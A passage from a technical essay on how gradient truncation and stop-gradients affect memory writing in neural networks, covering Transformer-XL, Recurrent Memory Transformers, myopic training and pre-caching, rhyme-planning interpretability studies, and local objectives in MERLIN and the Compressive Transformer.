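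The same cut removes only part of the gradient for retention. If the 0.9 is replaced by a parameter a, currently equal to 0.9, and u is set to 1, the single write at step 1 gives m₁₀ = a⁹, whose derivative with respect to a is 9a⁸ = 3.87. Truncated training treats m₇ as fixed in m₁₀ = a³ · m₇, so it computes the derivative as 3a² · m₇ = 1.29, a third of the full value. Truncated training can therefore teach a system to keep old content while giving it no feedback on how it wrote that content.

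According to *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019), people choose a truncation length by picking one longer than they expect the system's memory to be, or by trying several and comparing. The paper bounds the truncation error by assuming that gradients shrink quickly beyond the network's memory. In the example, the terms dropped by a cut after L steps add up to at most 0.9ᴸ/0.1, which falls below 0.1 at 44 steps. The assumption is reasonable for a state that fades, but much less so for a memory designed to prevent fading.

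### A cache behind a stop-gradient

Transformer-XL, which Zihang Dai and colleagues introduced in 2019, stores the hidden states of the previous segment, meaning the vectors that each layer computed for each token. The next segment can attend to them. In the notation of *Efficient Transformers* (2020), slightly simplified, a layer works on the joined sequence

h̃ = [SG(h_previous) ; h_current]

where SG is a stop-gradient. The current tokens supply the queries, which are vectors that each token uses to search. The keys that queries match against, and the values that a match returns, come from all of h̃.

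The stop-gradient applies to the old hidden states, and the layer computes keys and values from them with its current weights. A later loss therefore trains the matrices that turn an old hidden state into a key and a value, but not the layers that produced the hidden state, which learn only from the losses in their own segment.

The cache still works well. In *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022) retrained Transformer-XL on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity fell from 29.95 without a memory to 24.12 with a cache of 150 tokens. A perplexity of 24 corresponds to a choice among 24 equally likely words. Writing to the cache requires little selection because it stores a vector for every recent token in each of 16 layers, and the selection happens when the cache is read.

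Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, moved the cut further back. They train on segments of 4,096 tokens, but a layer lets each token attend directly only to the previous 512. A segment then holds eight blocks of 512, and the gradient can pass through all of them before it reaches the segment's edge. There the keys and values of the last block go into a non-differentiable cache for the next training step. (Since this cache holds finished keys and values, a later loss doesn't even train the matrices that computed them from the old tokens.)

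When the segment is the same length as the window, the design behaves exactly like Transformer-XL. This allows a fairly clean test of the effect of letting gradients reach further back, because two of the 12-layer models differ in almost nothing else. Longer reach lowered the loss from 3.62 to 3.60 bits per token on PG19, a collection of books from before 1919, from 1.45 to 1.43 on mathematical papers, and from 1.21 to 1.19 on program code. In a version that predicts the books one character at a time, the loss fell from 1.01 to 0.989. Hutchins and colleagues call the benefit modest, and on book tokens the gain is not much larger than the measurement error of about 0.01.

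Their other addition, which helped more, was a set of 512 state vectors in one layer. The layer updates these vectors at the end of every block through gates that mix old content with new. With the best gates, the loss was 3.53 on books, 1.24 on papers and 0.976 on code, compared with 3.58, 1.42 and 1.17 for a model without the states that used the same amount of compute. Gradients train the state updates across the blocks of a segment and stop at the segment's edge. They did not test cutting the gradient at every block, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on training the updates to help later blocks.

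### An open path with little signal

The writer can fail to train even when the gradient isn't cut. Hutchins and colleagues found that their model could learn to ignore the state vectors completely, and that it never recovered afterward. They suspect this happens because attending to tokens is much easier to learn than updating a state, so early in training the states hold little of use and the model stops reading them. The loss then no longer depends on the read, so the first factor in the chain rule is zero and the writer gets no gradient. Initializing the gates with a bias toward remembering prevented this.

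AutoCompressors may have a milder form of the problem. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (2023) trains existing language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to compress each segment of text into a few summary vectors that the model uses when processing later segments. Training also truncates the gradient through these vectors. The summary vectors missed some useful information that full attention could access, and adding more of them did not always help. A possible explanation given in the paper is a weak training signal, because a pretrained model already predicts very well from the current segment's plain text. If that is right, moving the cut further back would not help much.

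### Memory tokens trained over several segments

The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) of Bulatov and colleagues adds a few memory vectors at the start of each segment for reading and the same number at the end for writing. The final-layer outputs of the writing vectors become the next segment's memory. Text tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so no prediction within the segment uses these outputs, and only losses from later segments can train the write directly.

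Bulatov and colleagues varied how many earlier segments the gradient passes through, from 0 to 4. The table gives all their results for RMT alone, as perplexity on WikiText-103 and bits per character on enwik8, another Wikipedia collection. Lower is better for both.

| Text and segment length | Memory vectors | 0 segments | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, 150 tokens | 10 | 26.85 | 25.92 | 25.32 | 25.04 | – |
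| WikiText-103, 150 tokens | 25 | 29.73 | 24.91 | 24.85 | – | – |
| WikiText-103, 50 tokens | 1 | 31.33 | 28.71 | 28.44 | 28.40 | – |
| WikiText-103, 50 tokens | 5 | 30.32 | 27.05 | 26.83 | 26.75 | 26.67 |
| WikiText-103, 50 tokens | 10 | 30.69 | 27.95 | 26.62 | 26.37 | 26.25 |
| WikiText-103, 50 tokens | 25 | 29.75 | 26.32 | 27.31 | – | – |
| WikiText-103, 50 tokens | 50 | 29.75 | 26.03 | – | – | – |
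| enwik8, 128 characters | 5 | – | 1.241 | 1.231 | – | – |
| enwik8, 128 characters | 10 | – | 1.240 | 1.228 | – | – |
| enwik8, 128 characters | 20 | 1.301 | 1.229 | 1.222 | – | – |

Backpropagating across just one segment gives most of the improvement. With 150-token segments and 25 vectors, a memory with no gradient across segments scored 29.73, barely better than a model with no memory, which scored 29.95. Letting the gradient cross one segment brought the score to 24.91.

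The results are less stark with 50-token segments, where the model without memory scored 39.05. Adding five memory vectors lowered the score to 30.32, even though no loss from a later segment had trained what the model wrote to them. Backpropagating through one earlier segment lowered it by another 3.27, and going back three more segments lowered it by a further 0.38. About 70 percent of the total improvement therefore came from memory that the model had learned to write only through weights shared with the rest of the network.

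Some of these numbers are noisy. Two of the one-segment results varied by more than a point between runs, and with 25 vectors and 50-token segments, the second segment made results worse. Bulatov and colleagues report unstable training and exhausted GPU memory when they combined large memories with deep unrolling. The small gains beyond the first segment may also reflect the data more than the method, since few words in an encyclopedia article depend on information 200 words back that the nearer text doesn't also supply.

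Passing gradients between segments clearly allows a more compact memory. With 50-token segments, RMT scored 26.67 using five memory vectors, while Transformer-XL scored 26.54 using a 50-token cache, which amounts to 800 vectors across the model's 16 layers. When Bulatov and colleagues also gave RMT a Transformer-XL cache, the benefit of unrolling was hard to see. RMT scored 24.25 with no gradient across segments, 24.30 with unrolling over one segment and 23.99 with unrolling over three, but the three-segment model trained for twice as long and the model with no gradient across segments had a slightly smaller cache. Two models with about half the cache and five memory vectors, both unrolled over three segments, scored 24.53 and 24.47.

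Their tests on copying and reversing short sequences support the same conclusion. In one set, RMT passed no gradient between segments and still did better than Transformer-XL as the number of segments grew. It had as many memory vectors as there were tokens in a segment, so it did not have to compress anything when writing to memory and could learn to read whatever was stored there.

In *Compact Recurrent Transformer with Persistent Memory*, Mucllari, Daniels and colleagues (2025) use a small recurrent network to carry a single vector from segment to segment, and train it across segments with BPTT. (They write that RMT's training passes no gradient between segments, which the table above contradicts.) On WikiText-103, their 16-layer model reached a perplexity of 25.8, against 30.0 without memory and 24.0 for Transformer-XL. The memory accounts for only part of the improvement. In an ablation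 on a smaller set of news text, the memory alone lowered perplexity from 67.0 to 64.4, while a recurrent way of encoding word positions lowered it to 61.0. They did not vary how far the gradient travels.

### Where exactly the cut falls

Cutting backpropagation one operation too late can leave part of the writer untrained. Wu and Tu (2024) came close to this in *Layer-Condensed KV Cache for Efficient Inference of Large Language Models*. A transformer that generates text normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for every layer. Wu and Tu save space by storing only the top layer's, which all the layers then read. Each token therefore needs the finished top layer of the tokens before it, which rules out ordinary parallel training. Instead, they run all the tokens through the network several times, and each pass reads the keys and values from the previous one. The keys and values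 settle quickly, so seven passes without gradients and two with them are enough.

Backpropagating through only the last pass would take less computation, but the last pass reads keys and values computed in the second-to-last pass, so the gradient would not reach the weights that produce them. In the basic design, where no layer keeps its own cache, those weights would stay at their starting values. Transformer-XL avoids this by placing its stop-gradient on the hidden states, before the keys and values are computed. Wu and Tu expected the one-pass version to lose a lot of quality, but they report no result for it.

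Backpropagating through more than two passes did not help their larger, 1.1-billion-parameter model. Perplexity rose from 10.39 with two passes to 10.48 with three and 10.89 with four, and training time rose from 8 hours to 10 and then 13. A model with 50 million parameters improved at three passes and got worse at four. They found that backpropagating through more passes made training less stable.

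The opposite mistake is to leave a gradient path open by accident. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the known tokens in parallel and stores keys and values for all of them. The decoder processes the tokens in order, combining each one with its own final output for the previous token, and keeps a second cache of its recent keys and values. Detaching the decoder's output, the obvious recurrent state, leaves gradient paths through the decoder's cache. Detaching both still leaves paths through the encoder's stored keys and values. The forward computation is the same in each case, so one cannot tell from the model's predictions which paths are open. Showing that later losses cannot train earlier writes requires checking every tensor that crosses the boundary.

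Similar choices come up in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly to refine a hidden state, so the delay runs over iterations of the loop rather than over text. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how these models handle gradients. Huginn, one such model, trains with 32 iterations on average and backpropagates through at most the last eight. It also feeds a representation of the input into every iteration, so the layers that compute this representation still receive gradient through those eight. If the input entered only at the first iteration, the cut would stop gradient from reaching those layers. TRM-Att backpropagates through only the last complete recursion in each group, and HRM-Text lengthens the backpropagation path from two module applications to five during training.

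### Short lessons, long delays

Truncation limits which losses can train a write, but a write can stay useful for much longer because the weights are the same at every step. In the decaying memory, a loss at step 10 gives u no gradient for a write at step 1. But if other training sequences contain writes at step 9, those do train u, and the write at step 1 then uses the improved value. A parameter that handles only one kind of input gets no such benefit if that input always matters more than three steps later, because its truncated gradient is zero in every sequence.

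The Block-Recurrent Transformer is an example of the first case. Hutchins and colleagues compared it with a 13-layer Transformer-XL on five randomly chosen books and examined the 20 tokens, four per book, where it had the largest advantage. Seventeen were proper names. For 19 of the 20, the predicted word did not occur in the attention window, so the model must have retrieved it from the state vectors. The model could also recall a book's title and author more than 60,000 tokens after reading them. No gradient in training had spanned more than 4,096 tokens, so no loss at that distance had trained the model to store this information. Names often recur soon after they first appear, and learning to store them for short-range use presumably also helps the model recall them much later. Training also carried the states forward from segment to segment, so the model was trained to read states that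 held older content.

A learned way of updating the state may not keep working on longer sequences. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models trained by backpropagating through whole sequences, so sequence length alone set the credit horizon. In one task, the model had to say whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. Two versions trained on at most 40 bits were always right at 256 bits, while an ordinary transformer was at chance. The NTM had similar success at copying sequences longer than those it trained on. In another task, the model had to track the order of five objects through a series of swaps. After training on 32 swaps, a version with four decoder layers got 97 percent of the final orders right at 256 swaps. A version with one decoder layer was near chance at 256, despite high accuracy at the training length. Both had the same credit horizon, so the horizon does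 not explain the difference. Even the four-layer version fell to 56 percent at 512 swaps, with wide variation between runs.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Tallec and Ollivier remove the bias by making the cuts random. At each step back, their method cuts the gradient with some probability and scales up any gradient that passes to compensate. Suppose the probability is one third, so the gradient covers three steps on average, as in the example. The gradient is multiplied by 1.5 each time it passes a possible cut. It has to pass nine possible cuts to reach the write at step 1, which happens about once in 38 tries, and it then arrives as 14.9 instead of 0.39. The average is exactly right, but the writer usually receives no gradient and occasionally receives a very large one.

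*Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) trains a small function to predict, from a layer's activations alone, the gradient that would arrive from later computation. This prediction, called a synthetic gradient, can replace the missing δₜ₊₁ at the end of a truncated stretch. The function can learn without the full gradient because its training target is the next prediction, backpropagated through one stretch. In the decaying memory, with cuts every three steps, it would first learn that m₇ affects m₁₀ by a factor of 0.73, then use this to learn the factor of 0.53 for m₄, and finally 0.39 for m₁. The write at step 1 would then get the right gradient without a long backward pass.

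In a real network the prediction is only approximate, since the present activations don't determine what the model will need later. A wrong prediction also introduces its own bias. Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, proved that the method converges for linear and deep linear models. In their practical tests, all on feedforward networks, the layers learned drastically different representations than they did with true gradients. This suggests that a component that writes to memory might also learn to store its content in a different form.

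Neither correction seems to be widely used in the models discussed here. Le and colleagues tabulate about twenty ways of training looped language models, including plain truncation but not random cuts or predicted gradients. Zhang and colleagues discuss only full BPTT and plain truncation. One likely reason is activation checkpointing, which discards intermediate values and recomputes them during the backward pass. It saves memory and leaves the gradient exact but requires extra computation, so designers who can accept slower training have less need for an estimate.

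## The myopic transformer: what is lost when later losses cannot train earlier states

Designers usually cut the gradient at segment boundaries to save memory. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, cut it between every pair of tokens to find out what that gradient contributes.

A transformer's hidden states for each token work as a memory, because every later token can attend to them. In ordinary training, the gradient flows back through attention, so a poor prediction at token 50 adjusts the computation at token 10, even though the prediction at token 10 was only of token 11. Blocking this gradient removes that adjustment, but token 50 can still read the state at token 10.

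### Diagonal and off-diagonal gradients

All positions in a transformer share the same weights θ. To separate their contributions, Wu and colleagues give each position i its own copy θᵢ, take the derivatives, and then set the copies equal again. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

These terms fill the upper half of a square table with a row for each i and a column for each j. A diagonal term (j = i) is the effect of a position's computation on its own prediction, and an off-diagonal term (j > i) is its effect on a later prediction. A sequence of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but the number of terms in each group is a poor guide to how much the group contributes to the gradient. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open language model, the diagonal part of the gradient was consistently larger than the off-diagonal part.

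Earlier research found that a simple probe of one hidden state can often predict tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues propose two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that are no use for the present prediction, because the off-diagonal terms reinforced them during training. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the present prediction happen to be the ones needed at later positions. For instance, recognizing that a passage is in French helps predict the next word and every word after it.

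Myopic training keeps only the diagonal terms, which rules out pre-caching. More exactly, a setting of the weights θ̃ is myopic if

θ̃ minimizes Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ

The last slot holds the weights of the position that makes the prediction, and the other slots hold the weights that produced the states it reads. So θ̃ must be the best choice for present predictions, given the past states that θ̃ itself produces. The myopia gap is the lowest loss among myopic settings minus the lowest loss among all settings. If the gap is small, the model loses little by relying on breadcrumbs, the information that earlier states carry as a result of being trained only for their own predictions.

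A small gap could still hide a large trade. A myopic model might gain 0.5 by concentrating on the present and lose 0.6 for lack of preparation, for a gap of only 0.1. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the local myopia bonus of an ordinarily trained model θ*:

ĉ(θ*) = max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

Here the ordinary model still computes the past states, but a new set of weights uses them only for the current prediction. A large bonus, meaning a large gain in accuracy over the ordinary model, would mean that the ordinary model gives up a lot of accuracy on the current prediction to prepare for later ones.

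They also prove that gradient descent on the diagonal terms alone converges to a myopic setting if the loss is strongly convex. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the trained models give only estimates of both quantities.

### Which weights belong to the reader

Wu and colleagues stop the gradient at the old hidden states, as Transformer-XL does, before the model multiplies those states by the key and value matrices. They count that multiplication as part of reading, so the loss at token 50 still trains both matrices, and a myopic model can learn to extract whatever is useful from old states.

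Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, cut the gradient one operation later, after the model has computed the keys and values. The key and value matrices then learn only from each token's attention to itself. This is a stricter form of myopia and should reduce performance more.

### A sine computed ahead of time

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparing for later steps should help. At each step n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a random bit zₙ. The correct output is xₙ if the bit is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is 1. The value sin(10xₙ) is therefore never part of the correct output at step n, but it may be part of any of the next ten.

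A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10xₙ) in its first layer as soon as xₙ arrives, then adding up ten of these sines in its second layer when a 1 appears. A network that does not compute the sines in advance has to compute all ten and add them up within a single layer.

The table gives the loss divided by p, the probability that the bit is 1. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

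| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Myopic training barely did better than always predicting zero, and at p = 1 it did no better. With ordinary training, the most surprising result was at p = 0.01, where the network learned the task even though there was a 90 percent chance that none of the next ten steps would use a given sine.

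Probes confirmed how it did so. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is almost zero, so a linear probe can't find the sine unless the network has computed it. In the ordinary networks, the state after the first layer contained only the sine of the current number, and the sines of earlier numbers appeared after the second layer. This is clear evidence of pre-caching. It is unclear how much of the damage a larger network could avoid, since it might have room to compute all ten sines at the moment of reading. Wu and colleagues treat the gap as a property of an architecture and a dataset together.

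Multiplication, a less artificial task, gave a similar result. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained from scratch on products of numbers with up to eight digits, got 99 percent of four-digit by eight-digit problems right with ordinary training and 26 percent with myopic training. Padding the numbers with extra zeros improved the ordinary model because predicting the next zero is trivial, so the model can use those positions to work on the answer. Myopic training doesn't teach the model to do this, and the longer padding cut its accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 39 to 5 percent.

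### Ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The table gives the cross-entropy loss and the corresponding perplexity.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| Locally myopic (reads the ordinary model's states) | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |

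The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. Reading the past lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 percent, using states that no later loss trained directly. The small bonus indicates that the ordinary model loses little accuracy on the present token. For a model of this size on text like this, breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit of attending to the past.

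Preparing earlier states for later predictions still helps somewhat. At the start of a sequence, the myopic model predicted slightly better than the ordinary one because it could use all its computation to predict the next token. It fell behind as the preceding text grew longer.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the myopic restriction, on 10 million sequences from a large, mixed text collection. From the 70-million-parameter model upward, each larger model lost more from myopic training. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models.

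That trend is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result, because the Pythia runs started from ordinarily trained checkpoints, which off-diagonal gradients had already shaped. Some of the learned preparation may have survived the myopic runs, making the measured gap too small. Or the larger models may have had more to unlearn in a fixed amount of training, making the gap too large. All the sequences were also 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation for something a page later, and 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by training a large model from scratch.

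### Help from shared weights

Rofin and colleagues point out a third way for a state to acquire a feature that only later tokens need. Suppose a feature is useless for the prediction at position 10 but useful for the one at position 30. The loss at position 30 trains the weights to compute it there, and since position 10 uses the same weights, the feature tends to appear at position 10 too. They call this circuit sharing, and it still occurs under myopic training.

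They measured its importance in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but the network still represents them, though less reliably than the squares that do. By retraining the network and tracking each part of the gradient, they estimated what had produced those representations. The contribution from the loss on the immediate move was indistinguishable from zero. Later losses acting through attention contributed between 0.6 and 3.1 on the study's scale, and shared weights contributed between 2.9 and 9.9. Off-diagonal gradients did help, but weight sharing seems to have contributed more.

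Myopic training cannot teach some computations. In one artificial task, the network receives a run of random tokens and then has to output the token that most often followed "A". This takes two layers, one to mark each token that comes after an "A" and another to count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help any prediction until a later layer uses it, so no position's own loss trains the network to produce it. None of the myopic networks learned the task.

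On short children's stories, myopic training raised the loss of a very small language model from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap over six times that in GPT-2. The model's small size can't explain the larger gap, because Wu and colleagues found larger gaps in larger models. The stricter gradient cut probably explains part of it, and the different text and short training run may also matter. Grammatical features such as parts of speech were about as easy to read from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, which makes sense because predicting the next word already requires grammar.

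Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, an open language model from Google with 2 billion parameters. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mostly affected later tokens were often about code or formal structure. These features contributed less than others to a probe that predicted tokens up to five places ahead, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why such probes work. But the method shows only how the finished model uses a feature, not which losses trained it.

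### Competition between present and future

If one state has to serve both the present prediction and later positions that read it, the two purposes could interfere with each other. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) start from the same split of the gradient and insert an extra step after every token, so that each part acts on a different step. The token's own step writes the lasting memory, and the extra step makes the prediction. The model soon discards the extra step's keys and values. This design lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion.

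Most of that gain came from the extra computation. A control model had the same extra step but used it for both purposes, and the separated model beat it by only about 0.02 at every size. The advantage was larger, between 0.05 and 0.10, on text unlike the training data. So the two roles interfere mildly with each other, and in this comparison the effect on familiar text did not grow with model size.

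*LightMTP* (2026) trains models to predict several tokens ahead, which makes future tokens easier to decode from the final layer. Beyond some point, this extra information about the future makes next-token prediction worse.

### Rhymes chosen a line ahead

Evidence about larger models comes mostly from examining them after training. A probe that finds a future word in a hidden state shows that the information is present, although *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the probe may itself have learned to reconstruct the answer. If changing the state changes later text, that shows the model uses the information. Neither test shows which loss trained the state.

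Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used interventions, and *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes its main example. The model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the second line started, the state at the line break already contained a representation of "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" more often, and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed. A rhyme eight or so words away is little help in predicting the first word of a line, so this looks more like pre-caching than anything in GPT-2. The evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method for turning a model's internal activations into readable text. According to Machine Herald (2026), the company used it to show that Claude Opus 4.6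 also settles on a rhyme before writing the second line, and that editing the decoded plan changes the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Adding a vector to a single state at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it, even in models with a billion parameters. They conclude that implicit planning is universal. But the last word of the first line determines the rhyme, and any model that reads that word has to represent it. If a model attends to that word only when it needs a rhyme, changing the word's state will still change the rhyme, even though the model prepared nothing in advance.

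Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by intervening at the last word and at the line break. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme made Gemma-3-27B produce the other rhyme 63 percent of the time at the most effective layer. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where only changing the last word itself worked. The Gemma figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a wide margin, from 48 to 78 percent, but the contrast with the other models is large. Scale alone evidently doesn't produce a plan at the line break, since even the 70-billion-parameter model carried the rhyme information there but barely used it.

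*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes a later word and also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Qwen-3 models with 14 billion parameters met this definition on a short task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" led the model to write "an" instead of "a". On couplets, the Qwen-3 models chose a rhyme in advance but showed little sign of building the line toward it.

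The "accountant" result is good evidence of planning in their sense but poor evidence of pre-caching. The next token is "an", so anticipating "accountant" lowers the loss at that position. Myopic training would reward this anticipation, as ordinary training does.

Hanna and Ameisen offer a hypothesis, which they did not test, for why longer plans are rare. In pretraining, the model always continues from the correct text, whatever it would have written itself. If it fails to predict "an", the next input is still "an", and "accountant" is no harder to predict. The off-diagonal gradient can improve a hidden state to help later predictions, but no credit passes through the choice of a word. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

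How far ahead a model's states carry information also depends on the data. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the states of small models trained on next-token prediction carried information about distant tokens when the task was to find a path through a graph, but mainly about the next few tokens when the data were sentences from an artificial grammar.

### When the present task is enough

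A memory can therefore be very useful even if no later loss has trained its writer. GPT-2's myopic states worked well because predicting the next word of ordinary text is demanding and requires much of the same information as predicting later words, such as the topic, the grammar and who is being discussed. The sine task removes that overlap completely, and the benefit of memory almost disappears. The padding zeros in the multiplication problems come close to removing it too, because the loss at a position with nothing hard to predict doesn't train the model to store anything there.

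The length of the delay is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a cut gradient will do. A memory designer can learn more by asking whether the writer could do its present job well without the information the reader will need later. If it couldn't, cutting the gradient may do as little harm as it did in GPT-2. If it could, as with the sines, the writer needs either a gradient from the later loss or another present task that requires the same information.

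## Memories written to satisfy a local objective

A local objective can give the writer the present task that the myopic sine network lacked. It is a separate loss for the writer, computed at or near the time of the write, such as the error in reconstructing what the system has just observed. This loss can train a write however late the read comes, because no gradient has to travel back from the read. But it is only a proxy for later usefulness, so a writer can satisfy it and still leave out information that is needed later.

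### MERLIN stores what predicts its observations

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung et al., 2018) introduces MERLIN, a reinforcement-learning agent that moves through simulated 3D rooms and sees only what is in front of it. Its predictor compresses each observation from about 10,000 numbers to a vector zₜ of 200 numbers, which it appends to memory. Its policy reads the memory and chooses actions.

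The predictor's loss has three terms:

loss at step t = reconstruction error + return error + KL(q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ))

The model reconstructs the image, the agent's velocity, its last action and reward, and any text instruction from zₜ. It also uses zₜ to predict the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. The last term measures the gap between two distributions over zₜ: p, which the predictor forecasts from its memory before the observation arrives, and q, the corrected version afterward.

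The policy receives zₜ through a stop-gradient. The training algorithm also uses the policy's loss to update only the policy's weights, and the predictor's loss to update only the predictor's. When an action fails because a detail was missing from memory, therefore, no gradient reaches the encoding. The policy can still affect the encoding indirectly, because its actions determine where the agent goes and therefore what the predictor trains on.

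Reward shapes the writes through the return term, but only weakly at long delays. In most of the 3D tasks the discount is 0.96 per step at 15 steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 0.2 percent of its value. Information the agent needs minutes later therefore has to enter memory mainly because it helps with reconstruction or prediction.

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with two agents trained end to end by policy gradient. RL-LSTM has only a recurrent state, and RL-MEM has an external memory much like MERLIN's. The table gives each agent's average number of visits to a hidden goal in 90 seconds. After each visit, the agent was moved to a random place.

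| Task | MERLIN | RL-MEM | RL-LSTM | Professional game testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal finding | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline visible | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Larger maze | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

In these tasks, all three agents used truncated BPTT with a window of 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. A window ten times longer improved RL-MEM on a few tasks, but the agent still trailed MERLIN after much more training. The longer window didn't help on a task with three water mazes to remember.

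Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because the end-to-end agents also failed at a card-matching game in which the window covered the entire 24-move episode, while MERLIN found an optimal strategy. Reconstruction gives the network that writes to memory an error to correct at every step, even without a reward, whereas a policy gradient provides only a noisy score-function estimate.

MERLIN differs from RL-MEM in more than its write objective, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the gradient block. Wayne and colleagues tested that effect by adding and removing the gradients between the policy, the memory and zₜ on the goal-finding task. Performance barely changed, so the block itself brings no advantage, and the task gradient added little once the predictive loss was in place. But with a window of 1.3 seconds, the task gradient could not have carried much long-range credit.

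The most telling task takes place in a T-shaped maze. The agent first collects apples there while each arm contains an object that is worth nothing at that point. It then collects more apples in a long corridor, which takes longer than the BPTT window. Back in the maze, it finds a glass case displaying one of the two objects and has one chance to choose the arm that holds it. MERLIN learned the task because reconstruction had stored the objects in memory before they were worth anything, while the end-to-end agents stayed at chance.

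MERLIN also uses a fixed rule to add to each memory row, alongside zₜ, a discounted average of the state vectors that come after it. In a task where objects added or subtracted points, a classifier could identify an object's value from this average with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent from zₜ. Later events thus make an earlier record more informative without any gradient crossing the delay.

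Performance fell dramatically when the return term had too little or too much weight relative to the other terms. Too little made the state vectors insensitive to reward, and too much made them insensitive to the other senses. The version that predicted images best was not the best agent.

### The Compressive Transformer keeps what attention was using

Transformer-XL discards its oldest cached states when the cache is full. Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019), in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, instead compress every two to four old states into one and store it in a second cache. The best compressor is a one-dimensional convolution, a small learned function that slides along the sequence.

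Training the compressor on the language-modeling loss would mean backpropagating from a later segment, which requires a very long unroll for very old states. Rae and colleagues therefore tried two local losses. The auto-encoding loss trains a decoder to rebuild the old states from the compressed ones, so it penalizes any lost information. The attention-reconstruction loss compares the result of attending to the old states with the result of attending to their compressed versions, so the compressor can discard content that attention no longer uses without increasing the loss.

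The gradient of the compression loss stops before it enters the main network, because letting it through prevented learning. The paper doesn't analyze why, but one likely reason is that the network could make compression easy by producing hidden states that carry little information. With the gradient stopped, the transformer learns from the language-modeling loss and the compressor from the compression loss. The final task influences compression only by changing the hidden states and attention patterns that the compressor has to preserve.

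The table gives the enwik8 results in bits per character. Pooling replaces each group of states with its average or maximum and has no parameters to train.

| Compression function | Training loss for the compressor | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Language modeling, through BPTT | 0.996 |
| Max pooling | None | 0.986 |
| Convolution | Auto-encoding | 0.984 |
| Mean pooling | None | 0.982 |
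| Keep the most-attended states | None | 0.980 |
| Dilated convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.977 |
| Convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.973 |

The compressor trained on the actual task performed worst, behind even plain averaging. However, Rae and colleagues unrolled that model over only two sequences and halved the batch size to fit the unroll in memory. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full task gradient, but it does show that a good local loss can beat a truncated task gradient. The choice of local loss also matters, since training the compressor to preserve what attention used clearly beat averaging, but training it to preserve everything did not.

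This objective did not make the model lose rare details, at least on WikiText-103. The model's perplexity was only slightly lower than Transformer-XL's on the most frequent words (7.6 versus 7.8), but about 17% lower on words that appear fewer than 100 times in the training set (937 versus 1,123). An unusual name tends to come up again in the same article, so attention probably keeps returning to it.

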